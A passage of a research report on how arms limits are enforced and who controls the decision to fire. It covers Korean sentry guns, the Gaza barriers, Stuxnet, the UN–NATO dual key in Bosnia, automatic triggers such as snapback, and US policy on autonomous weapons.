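Most of this is a practitioner's judgment about what could go wrong. He can point to only one failure of a remote weapon station in the zone, in 2020. But that failure was caused by a broken firing pin, which is such a common fault that it makes his warnings about other mechanical failures easier to believe.

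### The SGR-A1

The Korean gun that people most often call autonomous is older. In September 2006 South Korea unveiled an armed guard robot built by Samsung Techwin and later known as the SGR-A1. The Commerce Ministry said it could raise an alarm and fire a machine gun or rubber bullets, according to The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*. *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve* (Farivar, 2006) quotes a deputy minister saying that it combined "surveillance, tracking, firing, and voice recognition systems". Neither statement made clear whether the robot or a person would decide to fire. The government was expected to buy 1,000 of the robots at $200,000 each.

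The evidence for an automatic mode is mixed. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) quotes the head of the Samsung team as saying in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could make the decision. One word is weak support for that reading, but he also cites a university report for the US Navy's research office that describes an autonomous function. In 2013 the UN expert Christof Heyns reported that people operated the robots but that the robots had an "automatic mode" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). It is unclear how many of these reports had independent evidence.

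Samsung consistently denied that the robots could fire automatically. In 2007 it said that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". In 2013 the company still said that a person in a remote bunker had to make the decision, according to TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*. Velez-Green suspects that neither Samsung nor the government could have admitted to an automatic mode, because of the bad publicity. If so, a denial from either would be worthless as evidence.

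Sources disagree about whether the robot was ever deployed in the demilitarised zone. Gizmodo's *South Korea's DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* reported in 2010 that South Korea had placed one there for a trial, with its guns operated from a command centre. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), states that no sentry robot had ever been deployed in the zone because the armistice bars weapons there. This reason is weak because the K-6 that failed in 2020 was inside the zone. SIPRI lists the SGR-A1 as already retired after experimental use in Afghanistan and Iraq.

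There is less doubt about another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to detect, warn and shoot without human help. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and then give the command to fire. The company told reporters that every customer used that mode. The fully automatic mode remained available, so changing a setting could turn the gun from a remote weapon station into an autonomous weapon.

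Velez-Green argued that a gun with a human on the loop could help keep the peace in Korea. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and an operator who must approve every shot could fall behind if attackers came in several places at once. A faster defence would make an attack less likely to succeed and so less tempting. He thought the risk to civilians was small because there were none in the demilitarized zone, and he reported that engineers had programmed the SGR-A1 to treat anyone there as an enemy. But people do defect across the zone, as Bosack points out, and a gun programmed that way could shoot one of them. Deterrence also depends on the guns surviving the start of an attack, and the guns around Gaza did not.

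### The guns on the Gaza fence

Israel's barrier around Gaza was about 65 kilometres long and six metres high, with cameras, sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. After a billion-dollar upgrade in 2021, Israeli officials called it "the Iron Wall", according to PBS. Israel had been using an automated sentry gun called Sentry Tech on the boundary since about 2007. According to SIPRI, the system detects a person and alerts an operator, who takes control, can speak to the person through the gun's audio equipment, and decides whether to shoot.

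These guns defended the border by keeping people away from the fence, but they did not enforce any agreed limit on the weapons Hamas could have in Gaza.

Hamas began attacking the system at about 6:30 a.m. on 7 October 2023. Dozens of drones dropped small explosives on the observation towers and gun positions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas and Hezbollah's drone warfare poses new threats to Israel's security* (2024). Snipers shot at the cameras. Other drones hit the generators of communications towers, and jamming blocked an alert from the army's headquarters in southern Gaza, according to the Middle East Institute. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that drones of this kind cost as little as $6,500 online. Hamas then broke through the fence in about 30 places and killed some 1,200 people.

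Accounts differ on how much damage the drones did. Israel Hayom (2025) quotes an informed source as saying that Hamas's suicide drones caused no significant damage to the defences along the fence. That may be true of suicide drones, which crash into their targets, but not of the drones that dropped explosives. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* says that drones and snipers quickly disabled the remote systems, which the army had relied on too much.

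A remotely operated gun needs an operator, a working camera and a working link, and Hamas attacked the cameras and links. An autonomous gun could have kept shooting without the link, which is an argument for autonomy. But it would still have needed sensors, and it would have been no more likely to survive a direct hit. More soldiers near the fence would have guarded against both kinds of failure. South Korea intends to move soldiers away from its fence, and North Korea could presumably buy the kind of drones Hamas used.

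### The Yellow Line

The line that now divides Gaza is closer to arms control. Under the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli troops withdrew to a boundary called the Yellow Line, leaving them in control of 53 per cent of the territory. Further withdrawal depends on Hamas's disarmament. Hamas has refused to give up its weapons, and Israel has expanded its control to about 70 per cent, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF completes Yellow Line barrier in south Gaza*. Israel is therefore using territory to press Hamas to disarm. But the immediate purpose of the shooting near the line is mostly to keep people away from it and to kill those whom Israel considers a threat.

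On 1 December 2026 the army announced that it had finished a ditch and an earth embankment along the southern part of the line. It had earlier described the barrier as part of a security zone with advanced "technological infrastructure", according to JNS's *Israel builds new barrier along Gaza's 'yellow line'*. The army has not explained what that infrastructure includes.

No published account shows a machine choosing a target by itself in Gaza. A single soldier operates each of the armed quadcopters there, which are small drones with four or more rotors, according to Syed et al. (2026), a study for Brown University's Costs of War project. *IDF lookouts warn of Hamas activity along Gaza's yellow line* (Weiss, 2026) reports that soldiers who watch the line complained in August 2026 that permission to fire was slow to arrive. People therefore still authorise at least some of the shooting. It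 is not known whether software picks out people for the operators to look at, or how long an operator looks before firing.

Descriptions of the equipment don't establish how much control people have over it. Truthout calls one Israeli quadcopter, the Lanius, "AI-powered", but a drone can steer itself through a building while a soldier decides whether to fire. The Jerusalem Post's *Inside the IDF push to deploy smarter, faster robots across the frontlines* calls a military bulldozer fully autonomous and then explains that operators control it from tens of kilometres away. It also reports that Israeli units are asking for machines with more autonomy. For now people operate the ground robots, according to TRT World's *How Israel's robotic bulldozers power a remote-controlled occupation in Gaza and beyond*, though later versions might run themselves.

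Israel presents its use of force as a response to danger. The ceasefire terms allow it to act against anyone threatening its troops or preparing an attack. For example, it said troops near the line came under fire on 30 November 2026, and that it then struck the Khan Younis area "to remove threats". Hamas-run media reported that a strike there that day killed a woman and a girl and wounded 17 other people. Israel has also used the terms to justify hunting down men who took part in the October 2023 attack.

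Palestinian accounts describe quadcopters attacking people who posed no threat. Truthout, in a series openly sympathetic to the Palestinians, calls the drones the main means of enforcing the line. It reports that nobody tells residents when the line moves, so they may wake up on the wrong side of it. It describes a July 2026 attack that killed one child and wounded another as they filled water containers. It also cites a UN commission's finding that an Israeli brigade's drone strike killed two brothers, aged 9 and 10, who were gathering firewood more than 300 metres from any soldiers.

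Outsiders can rarely check either side's version. Israel was not letting foreign journalists work independently in Gaza when Michigan Public's *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024) covered earlier shootings. Hamas-affiliated health officials in Gaza count more than 1,700 Palestinians killed in Israeli attacks since the ceasefire began. Nobody has verified the figure, and it does not separate civilians from fighters or drone attacks from other strikes. Seven Israeli soldiers died in the same period, at least three of them in accidents or from friendly fire.

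If the Palestinian accounts are accurate, having a soldier at the controls did not protect these children. When a boundary moves without notice, an operator can easily mistake a resident for an intruder.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company found malicious software on computers in Iran. Researchers named it Stuxnet and worked out that it was made to damage uranium centrifuges, which are tall cylinders that spin fast to separate one form of uranium from another. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet. Neither government has officially confirmed this.

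In 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and it imposed sanctions when Iran refused. Iran was therefore violating an imposed limit. But the Council had not authorised anyone to use force or sabotage, so whoever released Stuxnet did so without a mandate.

The computers that controlled the centrifuges were not connected to the internet. Stuxnet therefore spread through USB sticks and local networks, so that somebody might carry it inside. According to the most detailed published account, by the security company Symantec, Stuxnet checked each new computer for the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. Where it found a controller, it compared the attached equipment with a description in its own code. It looked for a large group of motor drives, from one Finnish and one Iranian manufacturer, running at the high speeds typical of centrifuges.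 If the equipment did not match, it left the controller alone.

If it did match, Stuxnet monitored normal operation for about two weeks. Then it made the motors run too fast for 15 minutes and returned them to normal. About four weeks later it slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes, and the cycle began again. These changes stressed the rotors and could break them, while the long quiet periods made the failures look like ordinary breakdowns. Stuxnet also hid its changes from the engineers' software. The German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner found that another part of the code interfered with valves to raise the gas pressure and replayed recorded readings so that operators would see nothing wrong.

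The usual estimate is that Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington based this figure on international inspectors' counts of the machines that Iran took out of service in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran's president admitted only to problems with a limited number of centrifuges. This model of centrifuge often broke down anyway, so Stuxnet may not have caused all the losses. Langner thought it had set the programme back by two years, but Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that the effect was small, since Iran kept enriching and expanded its capacity. Both could be partly right if Iran would have expanded faster without the sabotage.

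Stuxnet also spread far beyond its target. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 per cent of them in Iran. Sanger's sources blamed a programming error that let it escape from Natanz. Symantec and another security company, Kaspersky, traced the infections they studied to five Iranian companies, which suggests that Stuxnet spread from the plant's suppliers instead. Thousands of organisations had to clean their computers, but no physical damage has been confirmed at another site, so the check on the equipment seems to have worked.

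The people who made Stuxnet chose its target long before the attack, by writing a description that fitted a single plant. In that respect it resembled the cruise missiles of Desert Fox, but Stuxnet had to find the target itself, and its code determined when the sabotage began, perhaps months after its release. It could receive new instructions over the internet, but the control computers at Natanz were offline. So if Iran had agreed to stop enriching in the meantime, Stuxnet's makers might have had no reliable way to call off the attack. They did program it to stop spreading after a date in June 2012.

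### The cases side by side

| Case | Limit on arms, and mandate for force | Armed? | Who or what decided to fire | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean remote gun, May 2020 | Agreed demilitarised zone; the UN Command ruled that the return fire violated the armistice | Yes | Three officers in turn | The firing pin broke |
| SGR-A1 | Built to guard the same zone; its deployment there is disputed | Yes | A person, according to Samsung; other sources report an automatic mode | No known accident; its makers never dispelled the doubts about who would fire |
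| Gaza fence guns, October 2023 | No agreed limit; Israel's own border defence | Yes | Remote operators | Drones and snipers disabled cameras, links and guns |
| Yellow Line, since October 2025 | Israeli withdrawal depends on Hamas's disarmament; the ceasefire lets Israel act against threats | Yes | Soldiers, as far as is known | Reported killings of children and other civilians; the line moved without notice |
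| Stuxnet, about 2009 to 2010 | UN demand to suspend enrichment; no mandate for sabotage | No, but destructive | The program, under conditions its makers had set | It spread to about 100,000 computers, and its effect on enrichment is disputed |

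## Who authorises force: shared keys, vetoes and automatic triggers

The three officers who ordered South Korea's return fire in May 2020 belonged to one army and answered to one government. Human command of an international enforcer would mean command by a group of governments, which may disagree about what happened and how much to risk in response.

The number of parties that must consent before force is used ranges from many to none. The UN Security Council can authorise force only if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members vetoes it. Under a dual-key arrangement, two authorities must consent. A government acting alone needs only its own consent. Under an automatic trigger, a penalty follows unless someone stops it, and in the most extreme version nobody is able to stop it.

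The best-documented case of shared command is the Bosnian war, in which the UN and NATO each held a key to air attacks from 1993 to 1995. Much of what follows comes from *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), a UN report by Secretary-General Kofi Annan. Annan had run UN peacekeeping for much of the war and accepted that the UN shared responsibility for what happened.

### Two keys for Bosnia

The war began in April 1992. The Bosnian Serb army, which had far more heavy weapons than its opponents, besieged the capital, Sarajevo. In 1993 the Security Council declared Sarajevo, Srebrenica and four other towns "safe areas". Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali estimated that protecting them would take 34,000 more troops. The Council chose a "light option" of 7,600 troops, backed by the threat of air attack, and the troops took a year to arrive, according to Boulden in *NATO and the United Nations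 During UNPROFOR*.

The United States wanted NATO to bomb the Serb guns, but it had no soldiers on the ground in Bosnia. Britain, France and other allies had troops there and expected the Serbs to retaliate against them. After a bitter meeting on 2 August 1993, NATO agreed to prepare air strikes that the UN would also have to approve. Boulden calls this a partial victory for both sides, since the Americans got their threat and the countries with troops in Bosnia got some protection.

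Under the detailed rules, which NATO approved a week later, the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, had to authorise the first use of air power. After that, the UN's military commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe, an American admiral in Naples, had to agree on each air strike. In practice a civilian, Boutros-Ghali's special representative Yasushi Akashi, usually decided for the UN from his headquarters in Zagreb.

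The rules distinguished close air support, which meant attacks on forces firing on peacekeepers, from air strikes, which could hit more distant targets for a wider purpose. The UN's military commander wrote criteria for using air power but insisted on keeping them vague in public. According to the United Nations, he feared that if the warring parties knew how many deaths would trigger an air attack, they would stay just below that number.

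### The exclusion zone around Sarajevo

On 5 February 1994 a mortar round killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market. Four days later NATO gave the Serbs ten days to move their heavy weapons at least 20 kilometres from the city centre or put them under UN control. After that, NATO aircraft could attack any heavy weapon that was inside the zone and not under UN control. The Bosnian government also had to place its heavy weapons under UN control.

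This was arms control backed by force. The zone limited where the parties could keep weapons. UN soldiers guarded the collection points, and NATO aircraft stood ready to attack violators, with people making every decision to fire. The zone was partly imposed and partly agreed, because the UN commander in Bosnia, General Michael Rose, was negotiating similar terms with the two sides while NATO wrote its ultimatum.

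By the deadline the parties had moved or handed over many but not all of the weapons. The UN judged this good enough, and NATO did not bomb. Shooting decreased greatly, and life in the city became more normal for several months. Rose thought the threat of bombing was partly why the Serbs had agreed. The European mediator David Owen gave more credit to Russia, which sent its own peacekeepers to Sarajevo days before the deadline. Both may be right, since the Russian move could have given the Serbs a less humiliating way to yield to the threat.

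The zone left several hundred UN soldiers guarding weapons in Serb-held territory, where the Serbs could easily capture them. Some observers pointed out this serious weakness from the start. In April 1994, after NATO bombed Serb forces attacking another safe area, Gorazde, the Serbs took about 150 UN personnel hostage.

NATO could also refuse to turn its key. On 16 April a Serb missile shot down a NATO aircraft near Gorazde. NATO commanders complained that the UN had asked the pilot to pass over a tank several times to confirm that the tank was attacking. The admiral in Naples then said he would not approve any more attacks on small battlefield targets because of the risk to his aircraft.

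### The strikes of May 1995

On 7 May 1995 a Serb mortar round killed 11 people on the edge of Sarajevo. Rose's successor, General Rupert Smith, asked for air strikes, but Akashi refused. Later that month Serb forces took back heavy weapons from the collection points, government forces did the same, and Smith gave both sides an ultimatum. When the Serbs ignored it, Akashi authorised strikes at 16:20 on 25 May. Thirteen minutes later a NATO officer told him that six aircraft had hit two ammunition bunkers near the Serb headquarters at Pale. A dual key can therefore work quickly if both holders are willing and the aircraft are ready.

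The Serbs responded by shelling the safe areas, and one shell killed 71 people in Tuzla. After a second raid the next day, they captured or trapped more than 400 UN personnel and handcuffed some of them to likely targets. Serb guns kept firing, including from the collection points. Smith wrote on 29 May that he had orders to treat his mandate as "secondary to the security of UN personnel", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2015). His superior in Zagreb, the French general Bernard Janvier, told him to avoid anything that might lead to a confrontation.

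The Serb commander, Ratko Mladic, wanted a guarantee of no more air strikes in return for the hostages. Janvier said he refused to sign one, and the United Nations later found no evidence of a secret deal. The Serbs released the last hostages by 18 June. But Mladic had learned that he could influence one of the two keyholders by seizing its people. The National Security Archive concludes that the Serbs apparently learned from repeated rounds of limited strikes, hostage-taking and negotiation to probe, fall back if aircraft attacked them, and press on if none did.

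Using cameras and sensors instead of guards at the collection points would have left Mladic fewer people to take hostage. But the UN also had people elsewhere in Serb-held territory, and he could shell civilians in Tuzla however the guns were guarded.

### Srebrenica

Srebrenica's Bosnian Muslim defenders had agreed in 1993 to hand their weapons to the UN. Annan warned at the time that the UN was taking on "a moral responsibility for the safety of the disarmed" without the troops to fulfil it. By July 1995 a lightly armed Dutch battalion was guarding the town. Its requests for air support had to go through UN headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb before NATO could act.

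The Serbs attacked on 6 July. Over the next three days officers in Sarajevo turned down several requests from the Dutch, apparently without UN headquarters in New York hearing of them. On 9 July Janvier and Akashi told the Dutch to block the road into the town, and warned the Serbs that NATO aircraft would respond to an attack on this blocking position. The Serbs went round it. The UN thinks the Serbs may have taken the warning to mean that they could attack the Bosniacs freely if they left the peacekeepers alone.

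A new request reached Janvier on the evening of 10 July, and aircraft could have been ready within an hour. He decided to wait for morning because the pilots might hit their own side in the dark, and a Serb general told him the attack had stopped.

Around midnight the Dutch commander told the town's leaders that NATO would launch a massive air strike at six unless the Serbs withdrew, and he advised their fighters to stay well away from the front line. By seven the Dutch were in their bunkers, expecting the strike to start automatically, without another request. No automatic strike had been arranged, and their superiors were waiting to hear that the Serbs had resumed the attack. The UN never found out how the misunderstanding arose.

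The Dutch asked again, but the request took hours to get through, perhaps because it was on the wrong form or the fax line was down. Meanwhile the aircraft, which had been airborne since six, went back to Italy to refuel. Akashi gave his approval at 12:17. According to one witness, the Serbs raised their flag in the town at 14:07. At about 14:40 two aircraft dropped two bombs. After the Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch captives and shell the refugees, the Dutch defence minister asked Akashi to stop the attack, and he did. Over the following days Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

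Earlier strikes might have saved the town. Serb documents and officials indicate that the attack began with limited aims, and that the Serbs decided to take the whole town only when the UN seemed unwilling to stop them. But the Dutch commander advised against air support on 9 July because he expected an artillery barrage in response.

The dual key was only part of the problem, because NATO was willing to fly and most of the refusals and delays happened inside the UN chain of command, where officers at several levels could say no. The Dutch government formally held no key, but it ended the attack with a few telephone calls.

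### How the UN key came to turn

Ministers from 15 countries met in London on 21 July and promised a "substantial and decisive response" to any attack on Gorazde. NATO soon extended the promise to Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihac. Akashi objected that the new terms made air strikes practically automatic. Boutros-Ghali backed NATO's plan anyway and gave the UN key to Janvier, a soldier. It was still unclear what would count as an attack, and one senior UN official asked whether a single shell would be enough.

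On 28 August another mortar round killed 37 people in and around the same Sarajevo market. Janvier was away on personal business, so the key had passed to Rupert Smith. UN investigators concluded that the Serbs had fired the round. A UN unit leaving Gorazde was still on Serb-held territory, so Smith kept the finding from Mladic and sounded undecided in public until the unit had crossed the border. He turned his key at about eight in the evening without consulting his superiors or any of the governments that had sent troops, and UN headquarters found out six hours later.

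The admiral in Naples agreed, and NATO began Operation Deliberate Force on 30 August. According to Boulden, NATO aircraft flew 3,515 sorties and dropped 1,026 bombs. In the second half of September the UN and NATO judged that the Serbs had met the demands, which included withdrawing heavy weapons from around Sarajevo. A peace agreement followed in November.

The shorter chain of command only partly explains this success. The UN had spent two months moving its people out of Mladic's reach, and Croatian and Bosnian government offensives had weakened the Serbs. According to Bucknam's *Responsibility of Command* (2003), most professional officers thought air power was only one of several things that together ended the war. Two keys were still necessary on 28 August, but the UN's key now belonged to an officer on the spot who wanted to use it and had few soldiers left for the Serbs to capture.

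### What a second key prevents and what it costs

Participants at a 2015 conference on Srebrenica agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015). The evidence supports them, but the allies with troops in Bosnia would probably not have accepted a threat of air strikes without the dual key. They had reason to fear retaliation, since the Serbs took hostages after air attacks in April 1994, November 1994 and May 1995. A government may prefer not to send soldiers if it cannot veto attacks likely to endanger them.

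A second keyholder may also catch mistakes. Suppose two keyholders judge each proposed strike independently, and each approves 80 per cent of warranted strikes and 20 per cent of unwarranted ones. If both must agree, 64 per cent of warranted strikes (0.8 × 0.8) and 4 per cent of unwarranted ones (0.2 × 0.2) go ahead. If either can authorise a strike alone, it is blocked only when both refuse, so 96 per cent of warranted strikes and 36 per cent of unwarranted ones go ahead.

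| Rule | Warranted strikes that go ahead | Unwarranted strikes that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder decides | 80% | 20% |
| Two keyholders must both agree | 64% | 4% |
| Either of two keyholders is enough | 96% | 36% |
| Five keyholders must all agree | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring a second keyholder's consent blocks 16 more of every 100 warranted strikes and the same share of unwarranted ones. If warranted and unwarranted proposals are equally common, the second key is worth having when a wrongful strike does more harm than a missed one. The case for it is stronger if most proposals are unwarranted, just as most of the alarms in the Sinai were false.

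These figures hold only if the keyholders judge independently. Often they will not, since they may rely on the same report. On the morning of 10 July 1995 an explosion drove a Dutch armoured vehicle off the road near Srebrenica, and an officer reported that the Bosniacs had probably thrown a grenade. Janvier and Akashi both accepted this. Nearly six hours later the officer corrected himself and said the Serbs had fired on the vehicle, but by then his first report was on its way to the Security Council. If every keyholder believes the same false report, extra keys will not catch the error. Nor would an AI system acting as a neutral keyholder if it worked from the same data.

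An enemy can also put pressure on one keyholder. Suppose that hostage-taking cuts one keyholder's approval of warranted strikes from 80 per cent to 10. If both must agree and the other still independently approves 80 per cent, only 8 per cent of warranted strikes go ahead. Even if the other approved every warranted strike, only 10 per cent would. Mladic achieved roughly this effect in the early summer of 1995. Requiring more governments to agree gives an enemy more keyholders to pressure.

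### Permission to fire in Gaza

Permission to use force can also stall inside one country's chain of command. In August 2026, Israeli lookouts complained to Israel's Channel 12 about such delays. According to Weiss, one lookout had seen an armed person near the fence who seemed to be planting a bomb. The lookout alerted nearby troops, but permission to attack never came. "It gets stuck higher up," she said, and she blamed the politicians. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu denied that Israel had changed its policy. His office said that political leaders were not preventing the army from responding to threats and that the chief of staff had clarified the rules for opening fire.

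A reserve commander in central Gaza gave ynet an account that is hard to reconcile with that answer. He said his troops could no longer fire beyond the Yellow Line, and he linked the restriction to diplomatic talks about Gaza's future. The army had told troops to document Hamas's violations instead, as evidence for a possible later response. Yet on the day of the report, Israeli aircraft attacked a meeting of Hamas commanders at Gaza's port, well beyond the line. Somebody senior was therefore still approving planned strikes there, even if soldiers on the line could not fire at targets they saw beyond it.

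The soldiers described only the drawbacks of waiting. The commander's own example was drone footage of two unarmed men digging in the ruins and passing a bucket between them. He was sure they were from Hamas and up to something, but did not know what. Given the reports of residents killed near the line, some of the people soldiers were not allowed to shoot may have been harmless. Neither the lookouts nor the government gave figures on this.

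### Punishment without a veto

Mladic's hostages were useful to him because somebody could still decide not to bomb. An automatic trigger is meant to remove that choice.

Proposals to punish violations without a veto date back to the start of nuclear arms control. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for atomic energy to a new UN commission. Under the plan, an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work, and the treaty would fix penalties for violations in advance. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch said. Otherwise, the permanent members of the Security Council could block any punishment of themselves or their friends.

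Members of the Council would presumably still have had to vote on punishment under Baruch's plan, so it was not fully automatic. But the Soviet Union was usually in a small minority there, and without its veto, countries it considered hostile could have voted to punish it. It also objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. Dean Acheson, an American official who had overseen an earlier version, thought the punishment clause was a mistake because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

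The economist Thomas Schelling supplied the theory behind automatic punishment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Like Iklé, he saw that a violator may expect the injured side to back down. The injured side can counter this expectation by giving up its freedom to choose, like an army that burns the bridge behind it so that it cannot retreat. If the punishment will happen regardless, the violator cannot prevent it by bargaining, delaying or taking hostages.

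Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took the argument to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a Doomsday Machine, a computer connected to enough bombs to destroy the world, which would set them off if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. He also imagined giving it a long list of lesser acts forbidden to the Soviet Union. Such a machine would be frightening and almost impossible to stop by persuasion, but Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would be too terrible. He also expected the Soviet Union to build its own machine, whose list of forbidden acts might be incompatible with the American list.

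An automatic threat also works only if the other side knows about it and believes it. In a later book, Kahn described two drivers speeding towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. One driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, but only if the other sees him do it.

Because an automatic rule needs exact criteria, making them public also lets a violator do anything that falls just short of them, as the UN's commander had seen in Bosnia. Schelling's remedy was to make a threat partly uncertain, so that even a small violation carries some risk of a large response. That may deter small violations, but punishment will sometimes be out of proportion to the offence.

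### Snapback

Governments have used an automatic trigger for sanctions. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Security Council lifted its sanctions, but the United States and its allies wanted a way to restore them that Russia and China could not veto. Under Resolution 2231, any party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so under this mechanism, known as snapback, a permanent member that was party to the deal could restore the sanctions even if the other 14 Council members objected.

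The United States tried this in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Nearly all the other members said that it was no longer a party and had no right to start the process. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but almost all other governments carried on as before. The trigger was automatic on paper, but it still depended on other governments accepting that it had been validly used.

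Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, began the process on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September. Iran, Russia and China called their return legally void, and enforcement again depended on each government.

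Snapback overcame the veto but did not bring Iran back into compliance. It came three months after the strikes of June 2025 and did not prevent those of February 2026.

The dual key resembles a human in the loop because nothing happens until people approve it, while snapback resembles a human on the loop because the penalty follows unless people stop it. But under snapback the diplomats had 30 days to object, and the Council can lift sanctions that turn out to be unjustified. People might have only seconds to stop an armed machine, and any abort function would be useless once the shot had landed.

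For that reason, an automatic trigger is easier to defend for sanctions than for weapons. Schelling's argument depends on the punishment falling on the actual violator. If a rule had sent aircraft at once against whoever attacked a UN vehicle, the first report from Srebrenica on 10 July 1995 would have sent them against the town's defenders.

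## How control is built into the weapon and how it is lost

The makers and commanders of an armed machine have to set up human control in advance, because nobody can improvise it in the seconds before the machine fires. They can limit what the machine may attack, require a person's approval or let a supervisor abort, and program what happens when the link to the operator fails. Each of these controls can fail, and in arms control enforcement the party under surveillance has a motive to make some of them fail.

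### The American directive

The current version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds only American forces, but it shows in some detail what a government can demand. Its central rule is that designers must allow the people in charge of a weapon to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon but need not approve each shot, since the weapon can operate by itself once deployed (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Officials sometimes describe the rules as stricter than they are. One told the news site NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive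 does not require this, and it includes a category for weapons that attack without further input while an operator supervises.

It is more exact about time and place, requiring a weapon to complete its attacks "within a timeframe and geographic area" that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A gun in a buffer zone would therefore have to stop firing or get further operator input if its target ran out of the zone.

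The directive does not apply to mines or cyber capabilities, so neither needs approval under its rules, even though both can do damage when no one is operating them. A mine beside a demilitarised zone explodes when someone steps on it, and Stuxnet's code determined when the sabotage at Natanz began.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in an urgent case. Supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attack are exempt, provided they fire at objects such as drones and missiles. American troops policing a buffer zone could thus defend their camp with an automatic anti-drone gun without this review, but they would need it for an automatic gun aimed at people crossing the zone.

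### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter describes a future move from today's practice, in which a person starts each action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, the human would go from being in the loop to being on the loop. According to the chapter, the speed of future wars may also require "completely autonomous systems".

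The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for what their forces hit. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any. It is better evidence of what the Pentagon expects to do in the future than of what troops are allowed to do now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

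On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. It also requires faster adoption. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, worried that a quick revision might shorten testing or limit human judgment (Gallego (2026)).

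No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Meanwhile, it is going ahead with a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

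Congress may define the standard itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished in June, would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or stop it, with fail-safes that enable manual control (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Operators would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

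NOTUS objects that the bill never details what human judgment would look like. The objection is fair, because the list describes equipment and procedures, and a weapon could have every feature on it and still give its operator only four seconds to decide. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and negotiators were still working on a final bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. A separate bipartisan bill would also write human oversight into law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

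### Limits set before launch

Before activating a weapon, commanders can restrict it to one type of target, inside a fixed area, for a fixed period. These limits work without a communications link, so jamming does not remove them. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Restricting it to radars excludes most harmless objects, because few of them emit the signal of a military radar.

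Some arms control limits do not define a type of target. If an agreement bans every tank from an area, software needs only to recognise a tank and determine its location. But Sinai II let each side keep 75 tanks in the strip next to the buffer zone. A seventy-sixth tank would look like the others, so a machine might count the tanks correctly and still have no basis for choosing which one to attack.

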